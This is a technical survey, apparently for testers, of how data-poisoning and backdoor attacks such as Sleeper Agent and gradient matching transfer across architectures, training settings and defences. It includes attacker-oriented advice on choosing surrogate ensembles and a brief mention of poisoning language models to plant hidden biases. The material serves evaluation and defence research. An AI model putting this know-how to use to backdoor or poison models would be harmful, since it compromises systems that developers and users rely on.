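Most of the success rates so far come from victims that share the surrogate's architecture. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture has to rely on poisons crafted on one kind of network also working on another. Tests of this usually involve three networks: ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. ResNet-18 has shortcuts that carry signals past blocks of layers, as does MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. VGG11 is an older design that stacks layers without shortcuts.

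### The gap for Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested enough combinations of surrogate and victim to calculate the transfer gap for Sleeper Agent, their hidden-trigger backdoor. They used CIFAR-10, a poisoning budget of 1% and ε = 16. Each architecture had one training recipe, except that surrogates trained for 40 epochs and victims for 80, so differences between surrogates mainly reflect architecture.

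| Surrogates | Retrained on poisoned data | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same architecture as the victim | Four times | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| One ResNet-18 | Four times | (as above) | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Four, from the two architectures that are not the victim's | No | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | No | 70.3% | – | 46.5% |
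| Six, from all three architectures | No | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

The table gives two transfer gaps for poisons from ResNet-18:

$$\text{gap}(\text{ResNet-18}\to\text{MobileNetV2})=72.9-29.1=43.8,$$

$$\text{gap}(\text{ResNet-18}\to\text{VGG11})=75.2-32.0=43.2.$$

Subtracting the other two networks' success rates from the 85.3% on ResNet-18 victims would overstate the gaps by 10 to 12 points, because those networks are harder to poison even with a matching surrogate.

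The matched rates have standard errors of about 6 points. Souri and colleagues give none for the transfer rates, but if their standard errors are similar, each gap has a standard error of about 8.5 points and is roughly five standard errors above zero. Poisons from ResNet-18 clearly lose much of their effect on the other two networks.

The size of the loss is less certain, because the matched rate varies between experiments. Sleeper Agent reached 76.0% on MobileNetV2 and 86.6% on VGG11 when Souri and colleagues compared it with two older backdoor attacks. These rates give a gap of 47 points for MobileNetV2 and 55 for VGG11. A tester can avoid most of this ambiguity by measuring both rates on the same class pairs, with the same patch and the same images to poison.

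### How much of the gap a mixed ensemble closes

Let $A$ be the single surrogate, $B$ the victim's architecture and $E$ an ensemble that does not contain $B$. The share of the gap that the ensemble closes is

$$\frac{s(E\to B)-s(A\to B)}{s(B\to B)-s(A\to B)}.$$

For MobileNetV2, the ensemble of ResNet-18 and VGG11 networks closes 13.3 points of the 43.8-point gap, or 30%. For VGG11, the ensemble of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 networks closes 23.3 points of the 43.2-point gap, or 54%. If every success rate has a standard error of 6 points, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The ensembles probably helped in both cases, but the data are too imprecise to show that they helped VGG11 more.

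The attacks behind these shares also differ in more than their surrogates, because Souri and colleagues retrained the single surrogates during crafting but not the ensembles. Retraining had raised the success of an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks against ResNet-18 victims by 13.6 points. If it helps as much on unfamiliar architectures, a retrained mixed ensemble would close more of the gap than 30% or 54%. But retraining might also make the poisons more specific to the surrogate's architecture. If so, a single ResNet-18 without retraining would have transferred better than the table shows, and the ensembles would have contributed less than the shares suggest. Souri and colleagues tested neither a retrained mixed ensemble nor a single ResNet-18 without retraining.

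The comparison is fairer for ResNet-18 victims, because Souri and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 ensembles without retraining. Four ResNet-18 surrogates reached 74.8% success, and four surrogates from MobileNetV2 and VGG11 reached 63.1%. Leaving the victim's architecture out of the ensemble therefore lowered success by 11.7 points, with a standard error of about 7. A single ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining reached 63.5%, about the same as the four MobileNetV2 and VGG11 surrogates.

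The loss may be small partly because the victim is ResNet-18. Still, it suggests that wrongly guessing the victim's architecture does not generally lower success by 43 points, as it did for the other two victims. Those gaps were measured with one surrogate architecture and four retrainings.

The measured loss of success depends heavily on what counts as a different architecture. The ensemble of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 reached 70.3% success on ResNet-18 victims, only 4.5 points below the four ResNet-18 surrogates. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, built from the same blocks, so the attacker had nearly guessed the architecture. The same kind of ensemble reached 46.5% on VGG11, which is unrelated to either surrogate. Grouping both victims as "unseen" and averaging the results gives 58%, which describes neither case well.

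Averages in such tables can also mislead when they cover different victims. The published average for the single ResNet-18 surrogate, about 30%, covers only MobileNetV2 and VGG11. The average for ensembles without the victim's architecture, 53.6%, also includes ResNet-18, the easiest of the three victims. On MobileNetV2 and VGG11 alone, the ensembles average 48.8%, so comparing the published averages overstates their improvement by about 5 points.

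### Victims inside and outside the ensemble

Success is much higher when the ensemble contains the victim's architecture. In the test by Souri and colleagues, adding two networks of that architecture to an ensemble of four raised success by 25 points on MobileNetV2 and 30 points on VGG11. The matching architecture probably matters far more than the larger number of networks.

On VGG11, poisons crafted on the six surrogates succeeded more often than poisons crafted on one retrained VGG11 (85.4% against 75.2%), so the share of the gap closed would be 124%. The share can exceed 100% because the matched rate is not an upper limit. An ensemble can be a better attack than a single matching surrogate, and either measurement can be off by several points.

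*Witches' Brew* contains the result that readers most easily mistake for transfer to an unknown architecture. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on a benchmark with 100 single-target cases, a budget of 1% and ε = 8:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.0% |
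| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.7% |

Success on VGG11 rose only when the ensemble included two VGG11 networks. The increase of 27 points over a single surrogate is about five standard errors and accounts for most of the rise in the average. Geiping and colleagues conclude that a mixed ensemble lets one poisoned dataset compromise all three architectures. They are right, but the attacker crafted the poisons on the architecture of every victim in the bottom row. The row therefore measures how well an attacker can cover a list of known candidates. The same ensemble's success on a fourth architecture is unknown.

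The 8% success rate is low, but still above the 1–3% that four older attacks achieved on VGG11 in the benchmark. Even victims trained on clean data occasionally give a target the attacker's label, so a tester who reports single-digit success rates should also train victims on clean data and count how often this happens.

The transfer gap cannot be calculated from this table because Geiping and colleagues did not craft poisons on VGG11 alone or on MobileNetV2 alone. For VGG11, using the mixed ensemble's 35% in place of the missing rate gives a rough gap of 27 points. For MobileNetV2, adding two surrogates of that architecture raised success by only 2 points. Poisons from ResNet-18 may already have transferred almost completely, or two MobileNetV2 networks among six may have had too little influence on the average loss. A run with only MobileNetV2 surrogates would show which explanation is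 right.

An attacker can realistically cover several candidate architectures, since many developers choose from a short list of standard ones. Doing so reduces the attack's success on any one of them only a little. With ResNet-18 victims, the mixed ensemble had a success rate of 49%, compared with 55% for four ResNet-18 surrogates, a difference within the noise.

The backdoor results give an idea of when a mixed ensemble is worth using. Suppose an attacker thinks the victim is a ResNet-18 with probability $q$, and otherwise equally likely to be a MobileNetV2 or a VGG11. One retrained ResNet-18 surrogate then has an expected success rate of $85.3q+30.5(1-q)$ per cent, and the mixed ensemble of six has one of $68.5q+76.3(1-q)$ per cent. The single surrogate is the better choice only if $q$ exceeds about 0.73. The calculation somewhat favours the single surrogate, because the ensemble was not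 retrained.

A test report should state whether each victim's architecture was in the ensemble. Leaving out each architecture in turn, as Souri and colleagues did, takes more crafting runs than building one ensemble, but only those runs show what happens when the ensemble lacks the victim's architecture.

### SAPA on other architectures

He et al. crafted CIFAR-10 poisons on ResNet-18 surrogates and tested them on four kinds of victim, including a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas the convolutional networks in the other tests build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The poisons came from gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, each with and without SAPA, which optimises against a slightly worsened copy of the surrogate. The poisoning budget was 1%, with ε = 16.

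| Victim | Gradient matching | With SAPA | Sleeper Agent | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 75.2% | 30.2% | 37.6% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 31.9% | 37.4% |
| Vision transformer (pretrained) | 36.2% | 41.5% | 24.7% | 26.3% |

SAPA raised success on every unfamiliar architecture, by 5.2 points on average. In the ResNet-18 experiments by He and colleagues, a gain of this kind had a standard error of about 5 points, so none of the six gains would be convincing alone. The gains are also not independent if the same poisons were tested on several victim models. Still, six gains and no losses make it more likely than not that SAPA helps across architectures.

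#### Two figures for VGG11

He et al. report a success rate for Sleeper Agent on VGG11 of 85.8% in their main comparison of backdoor attacks, but 31.9% in the test of architectures above, under the same budget and bound. They also state that all their poisons come from ResNet-18 surrogates, which is very unlikely to be true of both results.

The figures make sense if the surrogate in the main comparison had the victim's architecture. Souri and colleagues measured success rates of 75–87% for poisons crafted and tested on VGG11, and 32.0% for poisons crafted on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG11. Each rate that He and colleagues reported fits one of these cases. The paper does not confirm this explanation, but no other fits as well.

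If the reading is right, the transfer gap is $85.8-31.9=53.9$ points. With SAPA, the matched rate is 94.3% and the transfer rate is 37.4%, so the gap is 56.9 points. SAPA strengthens the attack on both kinds of victim without narrowing the gap, which is consistent with its design, since its search covers only the surrogate's own architecture.

The same doubt affects the results for ResNet-50. Sleeper Agent reached 94.1% success on this network in the main comparison. If the surrogate was a ResNet-18, the attack transferred very well to a deeper network of the same family, but if it was another ResNet-50, the result involved no transfer between architectures. A tester should not cite the figure as evidence for either case.

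#### The vision transformer

Every attack had its lowest success rate on the vision transformer, but gradient matching succeeded there in more than a third of cases. So poisons crafted on a convolutional network can affect a victim with a quite different architecture.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the architecture. The transformer was pretrained, so it had already learned features from other data, while the other victims started from random weights. The experiment also included no poisons crafted on a transformer, so there is no matched rate from which to subtract the transformer's rate. Training a transformer from random weights, or pretraining the ResNet-18, would separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

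#### Single targets and backdoors

The two attacks differ most on MobileNetV2. Gradient matching succeeded almost as often on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-18 (68.5% against 73.1%), while Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 91.8% on ResNet-18 to 30.2%. Geiping and colleagues likewise found only a moderate drop for single targets, from 45% to 36%. These are raw differences between victims, not transfer gaps. However, Sleeper Agent reaches 73–76% on MobileNetV2 with a matching surrogate, so most of its drop cannot be due to MobileNetV2 being harder to poison in general.

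One possible reason is that a single-target attack only has to move one image across a class boundary, whereas a backdoor has to make the victim misclassify almost any picture of a class when the patch is added. Networks with different layers may detect the patch differently. Another possible reason is that more of Sleeper Agent is fitted to the surrogate, including the choice of images and the retraining. Running Sleeper Agent on MobileNetV2 victims with random images and no retraining would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, a tester should not use one type of attack's transfer rate to predict the other's.

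The perturbation bound also seems to matter. With one ResNet-18 surrogate, gradient matching's success rate on VGG11 was 59% of its rate on ResNet-18 at ε = 16, but only 18% of it at ε = 8. This fits the expectation that poisons transfer less well under tight bounds. However, the two ratios come from different papers, which used different targets and training lengths.

### Does transfer work equally well in both directions?

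Huang and colleagues crafted MetaPoison's poisons on ResNet20, VGG13 and a six-layer convolutional network, then tested each set on the other two architectures. Poisons crafted on ResNet20 worked much better on VGG13 than poisons crafted on VGG13 did on ResNet20. ResNet20's poisons succeeded more than 70% of the time on other architectures, about as often as on ResNet20 itself.

One possible explanation, according to Huang and colleagues, is that their VGG13 has no batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using the average and spread of the current batch. They suggest that this rescaling keeps the poisons from overfitting during crafting. Adding it to VGG13 and crafting the poisons again would be a simple test, but they don't report doing this. They advise crafting on the strongest architecture available.

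By contrast, Sleeper Agent reports that poisons from VGG11 succeeded on 57.5% of patched images with ResNet-18 victims, while poisons from ResNet-18 succeeded on 32.0% with VGG11 victims. Souri and colleagues included the VGG11 surrogate to represent an attacker whose model is weaker than the defender's. The weaker model did not put the attacker at a disadvantage, which fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks from simpler surrogates usually transfer better.

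But the two transfers involve different victims, so the 25.5-point difference doesn't prove that VGG11 is the better surrogate. A simple model separates the two influences. Write $R$ for ResNet-18 and $V$ for VGG11, and suppose that

$$s(A\to B)=\mu+u_A+v_B+h\cdot\mathbf{1}[A=B],$$

where $\mu$ is a common level, $u_A$ the quality of the surrogate, $v_B$ the vulnerability of the victim and $h$ a bonus for matching architectures. The four measured rates then give

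$$u_V-u_R=\tfrac12\,(57.5+75.2-85.3-32.0)=7.7,$$

$$v_R-v_V=\tfrac12\,(85.3+57.5-32.0-75.2)=17.8.$$

By this account, about 18 of the 25.5 points come from ResNet-18 being easier to poison, and about 8 from VGG11 being the better surrogate. Each estimate has a standard error of around 6 points, so the difference between the surrogates could be due to chance. The split is almost reversed with the matched rates from the comparison with older attacks (78.8% and 86.6%), which give VGG11 an advantage of 17 points as a surrogate and make ResNet-18 only 9 points more vulnerable as a victim. VGG11 is the better surrogate in both calculations, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

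The contradiction with MetaPoison is unresolved. The attacks differ in their goals and number of surrogates, the VGG networks differ in depth, and MetaPoison also recolours the images slightly. The raw rates in *MetaPoison* could also be due to VGG13 being easier to poison than ResNet20. A tester who can use only one surrogate architecture has no reliable rule for choosing it and should try at least two on a few cases first. Anyone reporting an asymmetry should give all four rates, including the two where surrogate and victim match, because the two transfer rates alone cannot show whether the surrogate is good or the victim is easy to poison.

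### ImageNet, Google's AutoML and language models

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues crafted single-target poisons on several common architectures and tested each set on the others, with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 16. The attacker used one downloaded network at a time and knew nothing about the victim. Some of the poisons made victims with other architectures misclassify the target, so transfer is possible at this scale. But each result averages only ten cases, with one victim per case, so its standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points, and the results are too imprecise to rank the architectures.

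Sleeper Agent's ImageNet results, 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, are not transfers, because each surrogate had the victim's architecture.

Two teams attacked Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trained image classifiers on data its customers uploaded. Customers could set a training budget and choose a class of model, but they could not see the architecture or the training procedure.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 to the service with poisoned dog images crafted on ResNet20. At each poison budget, the service trained 20 models, two for each of ten bird photographs to be misclassified as dogs. At a budget of 0.5%, or 250 altered dog images, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded, and accuracy on other images hardly changed. With 20 models, a rate of 15% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

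Geiping and colleagues tried the otter attack on ImageNet. They crafted the poisons on a pretrained ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.1% and raised ε from 8 to 32. The service limited uploads to a million images, so they used at most 950 training images per class. In all five training runs, "Labrador retriever" was among the model's five most likely labels for the otter, but it came first in only one.

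One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. All five runs used the same target, so the variation between them reflects only the randomness of training. By the definition of success used in the other experiments, the success rate is 20%, and the intended label's five appearances among the top labels do not count. Those appearances still suggest that the poisons moved the model in the intended direction. A model trained by the service on clean data would have shown how far, since a dog breed could plausibly be the fifth-ranked label for an otter even without poisoning.

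Both tests show that poisons crafted on a single known architecture sometimes work on a commercial system whose design the attacker has never seen. Neither gives a transfer gap, because measuring the matched rate would require crafting poisons on an architecture that the provider keeps secret. The service's training procedure was also unknown, so any loss of success could come from that instead of the architecture. Both tests date from 2020, so they can't show how vulnerable current services are.

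Poisoning can transfer between model families in text as well as images. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned text gave language models from several families a hidden bias, though the strength of the bias varied widely between models.

### How the choice of networks biases the result

The choice of surrogates has distorted published results on test-time attacks. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) re-examined attacks that use an ensemble of surrogates and then refine the altered image by querying the target model. From tests in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they concluded that earlier evaluations had been systematically too optimistic.

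The settings differ in how closely the surrogates resemble the target. The attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the target's family, but success fell sharply when they came from other families, and there the specialised methods did worse than a simple average over the surrogates. Brau and colleagues infer that similarity between surrogate and target explains most of the gains that earlier papers had credited to better algorithms. Refining the image using the target's outputs also never beat the simple average.

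The number of surrogates also varied from paper to paper. Of the eight attacks that Brau and colleagues list, most used three or four, but one used ten and another twenty. A larger pool is more likely to contain a model closely related to the target, so an attack can look better just because it used more surrogates.

These results come from fixed models, not victims that learn from the altered data, so the numbers don't carry over to poisoning, though the bias very likely does. The ensemble with ResNet-34 did far better on ResNet-18 than on VGG11, and a paper that tested only on ResNets would have reported 70% success against an "unknown" architecture. Comparisons of two poisoning methods should therefore use the same surrogates for both, and report results for victims from the surrogates' families separately from results for all others.

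A small number of victim architectures is a further weakness of every experiment described here. Take the three rates that Souri and colleagues obtained with the victim's architecture left out, 63.1%, 42.4% and 55.3%. Their mean is 53.6% and their standard deviation 10.5 points. If architectures were random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next one would be

$$53.6\pm 4.30\times 10.5\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac13}\approx 53.6\pm 52,$$

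which runs from about 2% to beyond 100%. The factor 4.30 is so large because three values say little about their own spread. With ten architectures and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would shrink to about 54 ± 25. Adding victims of an architecture already in the test makes its own rate more precise, but only new architectures narrow the range for one that nobody has tried.

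## Victims trained with different settings or different data

A victim can share the surrogate's architecture but train differently, for example at another learning rate, for more epochs or on other data. The transfer gap applies here too, with $A$ and $B$ as training recipes instead of architectures. Published tests rarely include poisons crafted on a surrogate trained with the victim's recipe, so most of the figures below are raw changes in success rather than transfer gaps.

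### Learning rate, batch size and regularisation

Huang and colleagues crafted MetaPoison's poisons on a six-layer convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images and no weight decay or augmentation. They then varied the victims' learning rate, batch size and regularisation. For each setting they used ten bird photographs that the poisons were meant to make victims label as dogs, and trained 30 victims per photograph at a 1% poison budget. The poisons were quite robust, and random crops and flips or large changes in learning rate or batch size lowered their success only somewhat.

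With only ten targets, the test could have missed small losses. If the effect of a new setting has a standard deviation of 20 points across targets, the average effect has a standard error of at least 6 points.

In the ImageNet experiments by Geiping and colleagues, the downloaded surrogates and the victims also had different training recipes. At a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the poisons still succeeded 80% of the time on newly trained ResNet-18 victims, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact recipe.

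Hyperparameters can matter more in test-time attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the victim's learning rate (0.0001 to 0.4), batch size (32 to 2,048), weight decay and momentum. They attacked the victims with images crafted on ten surrogates trained with default settings. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to these images by up to 64%. They attribute this to a less smooth loss surface at low learning rates, whose gradients align less well with those of a typical surrogate. Against attackers who query the victim directly, a higher learning rate helped.

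Poisoning may behave differently, because the learning rate also determines how far each batch of poisons moves the victim's weights.

### Optimiser, Cutout, mixup and sharpness-aware training

He and colleagues changed the victim's training method while keeping ResNet-18, a 1% budget and ε = 16. The baseline victims used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The alternatives were:

- Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight
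- Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training picture
- mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels
- sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of weight space.

| Victim's training | Gradient matching | Change | Sleeper Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 73.1% | – | 91.8% | – |
| Adam | 80.2% | +7.1 | 92.3% | +0.5 |
| Cutout | 82.4% | +9.3 | 97.8% | +6.0 |
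| Mixup | 58.4% | −14.7 | 69.7% | −22.1 |
| Sharpness-aware | 74.3% | +1.2 | 79.9% | −11.9 |

Judging by the errors in the paper's main experiments, a change in attack success has a standard error of about 5 points for gradient matching and 3 for Sleeper Agent. Mixup clearly weakened both attacks. Cutout increased the success of each by just under two standard errors, and the two increases together make it likely that Cutout helps the attacker. An unfamiliar training method can therefore raise attack success as well as lower it.

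He and colleagues suggest that mixup works by drastically changing the training data. The formula for a blend makes this more concrete. If a poison $x_i+\Delta_i$ receives weight $\lambda$ and another picture $x_j$ receives the rest, the victim trains on

$$\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j+\lambda\Delta_i.$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, a perturbation of 16 shrinks to 8, and the second picture partly covers it. Cutout leaves the visible part of each poison at full strength. Because Cutout sometimes hides the main object, it may even make the victim rely more on faint patterns spread across the picture, but He and colleagues did not test this.

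They also did not craft poisons on surrogates trained with mixup. Some of the 15-point drop in gradient matching could remain even if the attacker knew about the mixup and crafted poisons with it in mind.

With sharpness-aware training, Sleeper Agent lost 12 points and gradient matching hardly changed. Under Zimmer and Karame's explanation for test-time attacks, transfer should have become easier, because flat regions of weight space tend to go with smoother loss surfaces. A tester should therefore not use results on test-time attacks to predict even the direction of an effect on poisoning.

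SAPA, the sharpness-aware attack, raised success under all five training methods, by 5 to 8 points for single targets and 2 to 7 points for backdoors. One training method would have been enough to show that SAPA improves an attack. But the success rate itself, which matters more when testing a defence, depended heavily on the training method.

### Length of training

He and colleagues had a 72.9% success rate with gradient matching at ε = 16, compared with about 90% in the original experiments. They attribute the drop to training victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. The 17-point difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

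In an appendix, He and colleagues compare 40 with 160 epochs at ε = 16 and ε = 8. They report that longer training reduced the poisons' success slightly, so training length may explain only part of the 17-point difference. The learning-rate schedules also differ. The original victims spent 14 epochs at the initial rate of 0.1, while He and colleagues' victims spent 80, so the time at a high learning rate grew by a larger factor than the total training length.

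A third experiment also suggests that factors other than training length affect success. Gradient matching reached 45% on ResNet-18 at ε = 8 on a benchmark whose victims train for 200 epochs, compared with 35.4% for He and colleagues after 160 epochs. If training length alone determined success, the benchmark figure should have been the lower one. However, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the targets differed.

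Longer training did not undo the other attacks. Huang and colleagues tracked 72 ResNet20 victims at each of three poison budgets for 200 epochs, using one target bird. The networks fitted their training data almost perfectly after about 50 epochs. The adversarial loss settled at a different level for each budget and remained near that level until training ended. At a 5% budget, almost every victim misclassified the bird. At 0.5%, the loss stayed near the boundary between success and failure, so the result for a single victim could depend on when training stopped.

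He et al. also trained backdoor victims for 500 epochs and, separately, with a cyclical learning rate. The attack remained strong in both cases. They left single-target attacks out of this test because one victim shows only whether the attack succeeded on one target. Averaging over many victims and targets would have solved that problem.

### Attacks that failed under small changes of setup

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) re-created the experiments behind four older attacks and then changed one part of the setup at a time. Feature collision and Convex Polytope each have a single target, and the other two attacks are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor perturbs pictures to make their real content hard to learn and adds a patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes poisons resemble patched pictures in feature space. Each result comes from 100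 trials with randomly drawn targets.

| Attack | Original setup | With normalisation, augmentation and SGD | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Target image mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 16% | 7% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 100% | 40% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 2% | – |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 25% | – |

(The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for Convex Polytope.)

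Ordinary training practices defeated most of these attacks. Nearly every modern image classifier uses augmentation and normalisation, which rescales pixel values to a standard range. The network in the original feature-collision setup reached only 74% accuracy on clean test images, while the same architecture reached 82–86% with normalisation and augmentation.

Most of these losses occurred because the original success rates depended on unusual conditions, not because of a transfer gap. In the feature-collision, Convex Polytope and hidden-trigger experiments, the victim started from the same pretrained network that the attacker used to craft the poisons. The attacker also knew about the changed setup and still did worse.

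Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their figures support this for only one of the two attacks they tested with both optimisers. With normalisation and augmentation, switching from Adam to SGD lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12%, but feature collision's rose from 42% to 51%, a difference within the noise. The evidence on augmentation is stronger, because the original hidden-trigger setup already used normalisation and SGD, so augmentation alone accounts for the fall in that attack's success rate from 69% to 11%.

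In response, the researchers built a benchmark that several later papers use. It draws targets at random from a fixed seed and trains victims with normalisation, augmentation and a decaying learning rate. Against ResNet-18 victims trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching exceeded a 3% success rate.

That ranking did not hold on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. With 250 poisons and a VGG16 victim, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials and gradient matching in 32%. The architecture and budget changed along with the data, so the cause is unclear, and 25 trials are too few to distinguish 44% from 32%. But Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose from 3% to 44%, so it is risky to drop an attack from a test because it failed on CIFAR-10.

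### Larger, smaller and incomplete datasets

The difficulty of an attack can change with the size of the training set, even when the poison budget stays at the same percentage. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 poisons among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same increase in size. A test report should therefore give the number of poisons and the size of the dataset as well as the percentage.

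The victim may also collect only some of the attacker's images, or use clean images that the attacker has never seen. Geiping and colleagues tested both possibilities on ImageNet by removing images at random. In one test, they removed images only from the victim's training data. In the other, they trained the surrogate and the victim on different random subsets.

| Data removed | Victim's data only | Surrogate's and victim's data |
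|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |

When half the data was removed from both the surrogate's and the victim's training sets, only about half of the victim's images were also in the surrogate's set. When 70% was removed, about 30% were. The attack still worked in most runs, which fits with gradient matching's objective not including clean images.

Each rate comes from only five runs, however. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and five in five with any rate above about 48%. The experiment shows that the attack can still work after a large loss of data, but it can't measure how far its success rate falls.

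The removal also affected clean and poisoned images alike, so the poisons' share of the training set stayed roughly the same. Geiping and colleagues motivate the test with an attacker who posts 1,000 poisoned images, of which the victim collects 300. The victim would probably use clean images in place of the missing 700, which would reduce the poisons' share to 30% of what the attacker planned. A test of that case should remove only poisons and replace them with clean images.

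Losing poisons might also spoil the alignment that crafting achieved, because gradient matching aligns the sum of the poisons' gradients and not each gradient separately. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of poison $i$, $G$ the sum over all poisons, and $c$ the cosine between $G$ and the adversarial gradient. If each poison reaches the victim with probability $f$, the cosine for the remaining poisons is roughly

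$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1-f}{f}\cdot\dfrac{\sum_i\|g_i\|^2}{\|G\|^2}}}.$$

For 500 poisons with identical gradients, the last ratio is 1/500, and losing 70% of the poisons hardly changes the cosine. If the gradients are all orthogonal, the ratio is 1 and the same loss reduces the cosine to $0.55c$. A tester can compute this ratio on the surrogate before training any victims.

MetaPoison's poisons evidently do not depend on one another. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisoned dog pictures together, drew 500 of them and compared these with poisons crafted from the same 500 pictures alone. The poisons drawn from the larger set worked better. The researchers repeated the crafting six times and trained 300 victims on each set, but used only one target bird. They suggest the difference may arise because having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier.

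The main experiments that varied the budget also drew their smaller sets from a common set of 5,000 poisons. Crafting 500 poisons directly may therefore produce a weaker attack than the published 1% results suggest.

### From supervised to contrastive training

The victim could also use a different kind of learning, such as contrastive learning, in which a network learns features without labels by giving similar features to two altered views of the same picture. Most methods also push the features of different pictures apart. The developer then uses labels to train a linear classifier on these features.

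Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether poisons can survive this change. Their attacks alter every training image and aim to lower accuracy on all test images, so lower figures below mean a stronger attack. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. SimCLR and BYOL are contrastive methods, and supervised contrastive learning uses labels to decide which images should have similar features.

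| Poisons crafted for | Supervised victim | Supervised contrastive victim | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisons | 94.6% | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Supervised learning | 18.5% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| SimCLR | 93.8% | 94.2% | 38.7% | 87.3% |
| Supervised and contrastive learning | 37.3% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 38.6% |

Poisons crafted for supervised learning lowered a supervised victim's accuracy by 76 points but a SimCLR victim's by only 2. Poisons crafted for SimCLR barely affected BYOL, even though both methods are contrastive.

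Liu and colleagues crafted the poisons in the last row by alternating between contrastive and supervised phases. In each phase, they trained a network with that phase's loss, then adjusted the perturbations to lower it. The phases shared all of the network except its last layer. For the contrastive phase, they used a general loss that rewards similar features for two views of a picture and an even spread of features overall, because poisons made with it transferred better between contrastive methods.

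Supervised contrastive victims recovered to 84% accuracy when the attack used two separate networks, compared with 42% when it used a shared one. However, the broader attack hurt supervised victims less than the specialised poisons did.

The size of these effects does not carry over to targeted attacks with a 1% budget, because victims in the same study recovered sharply as soon as part of the training data was clean. But gradient matching would probably also struggle against contrastive training, since it aligns gradients of a loss that uses labels, and SimCLR and BYOL learn features without labels. A tester who expects such victims should include contrastive surrogates when crafting poisons.

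### Which settings to vary

A tester should start with realistic victims, trained with normalisation, standard augmentation and a full-length schedule. Without these, an attack may look strong only because the victim is unrealistic.

Mixup is the first setting to vary, since it had the largest measured effect on both gradient matching and Sleeper Agent. For single-target attacks, the next is training length, using one short schedule and one of at least 160 epochs. If outsiders supply the data, the tester should also vary how many of the poisons reach the victim. For backdoors, sharpness-aware training is also worth testing.

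Tests need not vary the batch size or make moderate changes to the learning rate. They also need not compare SGD with Adam when victims train from random weights. The evidence for this comes from only a few attacks on CIFAR-10, so a quick check on some cases is sensible when the attack is new. One further run should change several settings at once, because two changes that are harmless separately may do damage together, which tests of single changes would miss.

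All recipes should use the same poisons and targets. If the change in success varies between cases with a standard deviation of 30 points, a 15-point change reaches two standard errors with 16 cases, but a 5-point change does so only with 144.

Defended and undefended victims also need the same training recipe. In tests by He and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded 82.4% of the time with Cutout and 58.4% with mixup. A tester who trained the undefended victims with Cutout and the defended ones with mixup could credit a useless defence with a 24-point reduction in attack success.

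## Victims that use a defence

Poisons crafted on a surrogate can work on a victim because the two networks train in similar ways. A defence usually changes the victim's training, for example by deleting suspicious images or adding noise to the gradients. If the attacker doesn't know about the defence, the surrogate trains without it, and this added mismatch alone can weaken the poisons.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that their defence worked extremely well against attackers with an ordinary surrogate. But they note that most changes to the training procedure, such as new augmentations, learning rates or optimiser settings, would also mislead such an attacker. Such protection lasts only until the attacker learns of the change and trains the surrogate the same way.

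Write $O$ for ordinary training and $D$ for training with the defence, so that $s(O\to D)$ is the success rate of poisons crafted on an ordinary surrogate against a defended victim. The drop in success that a simple before-and-after test measures then splits into two parts:

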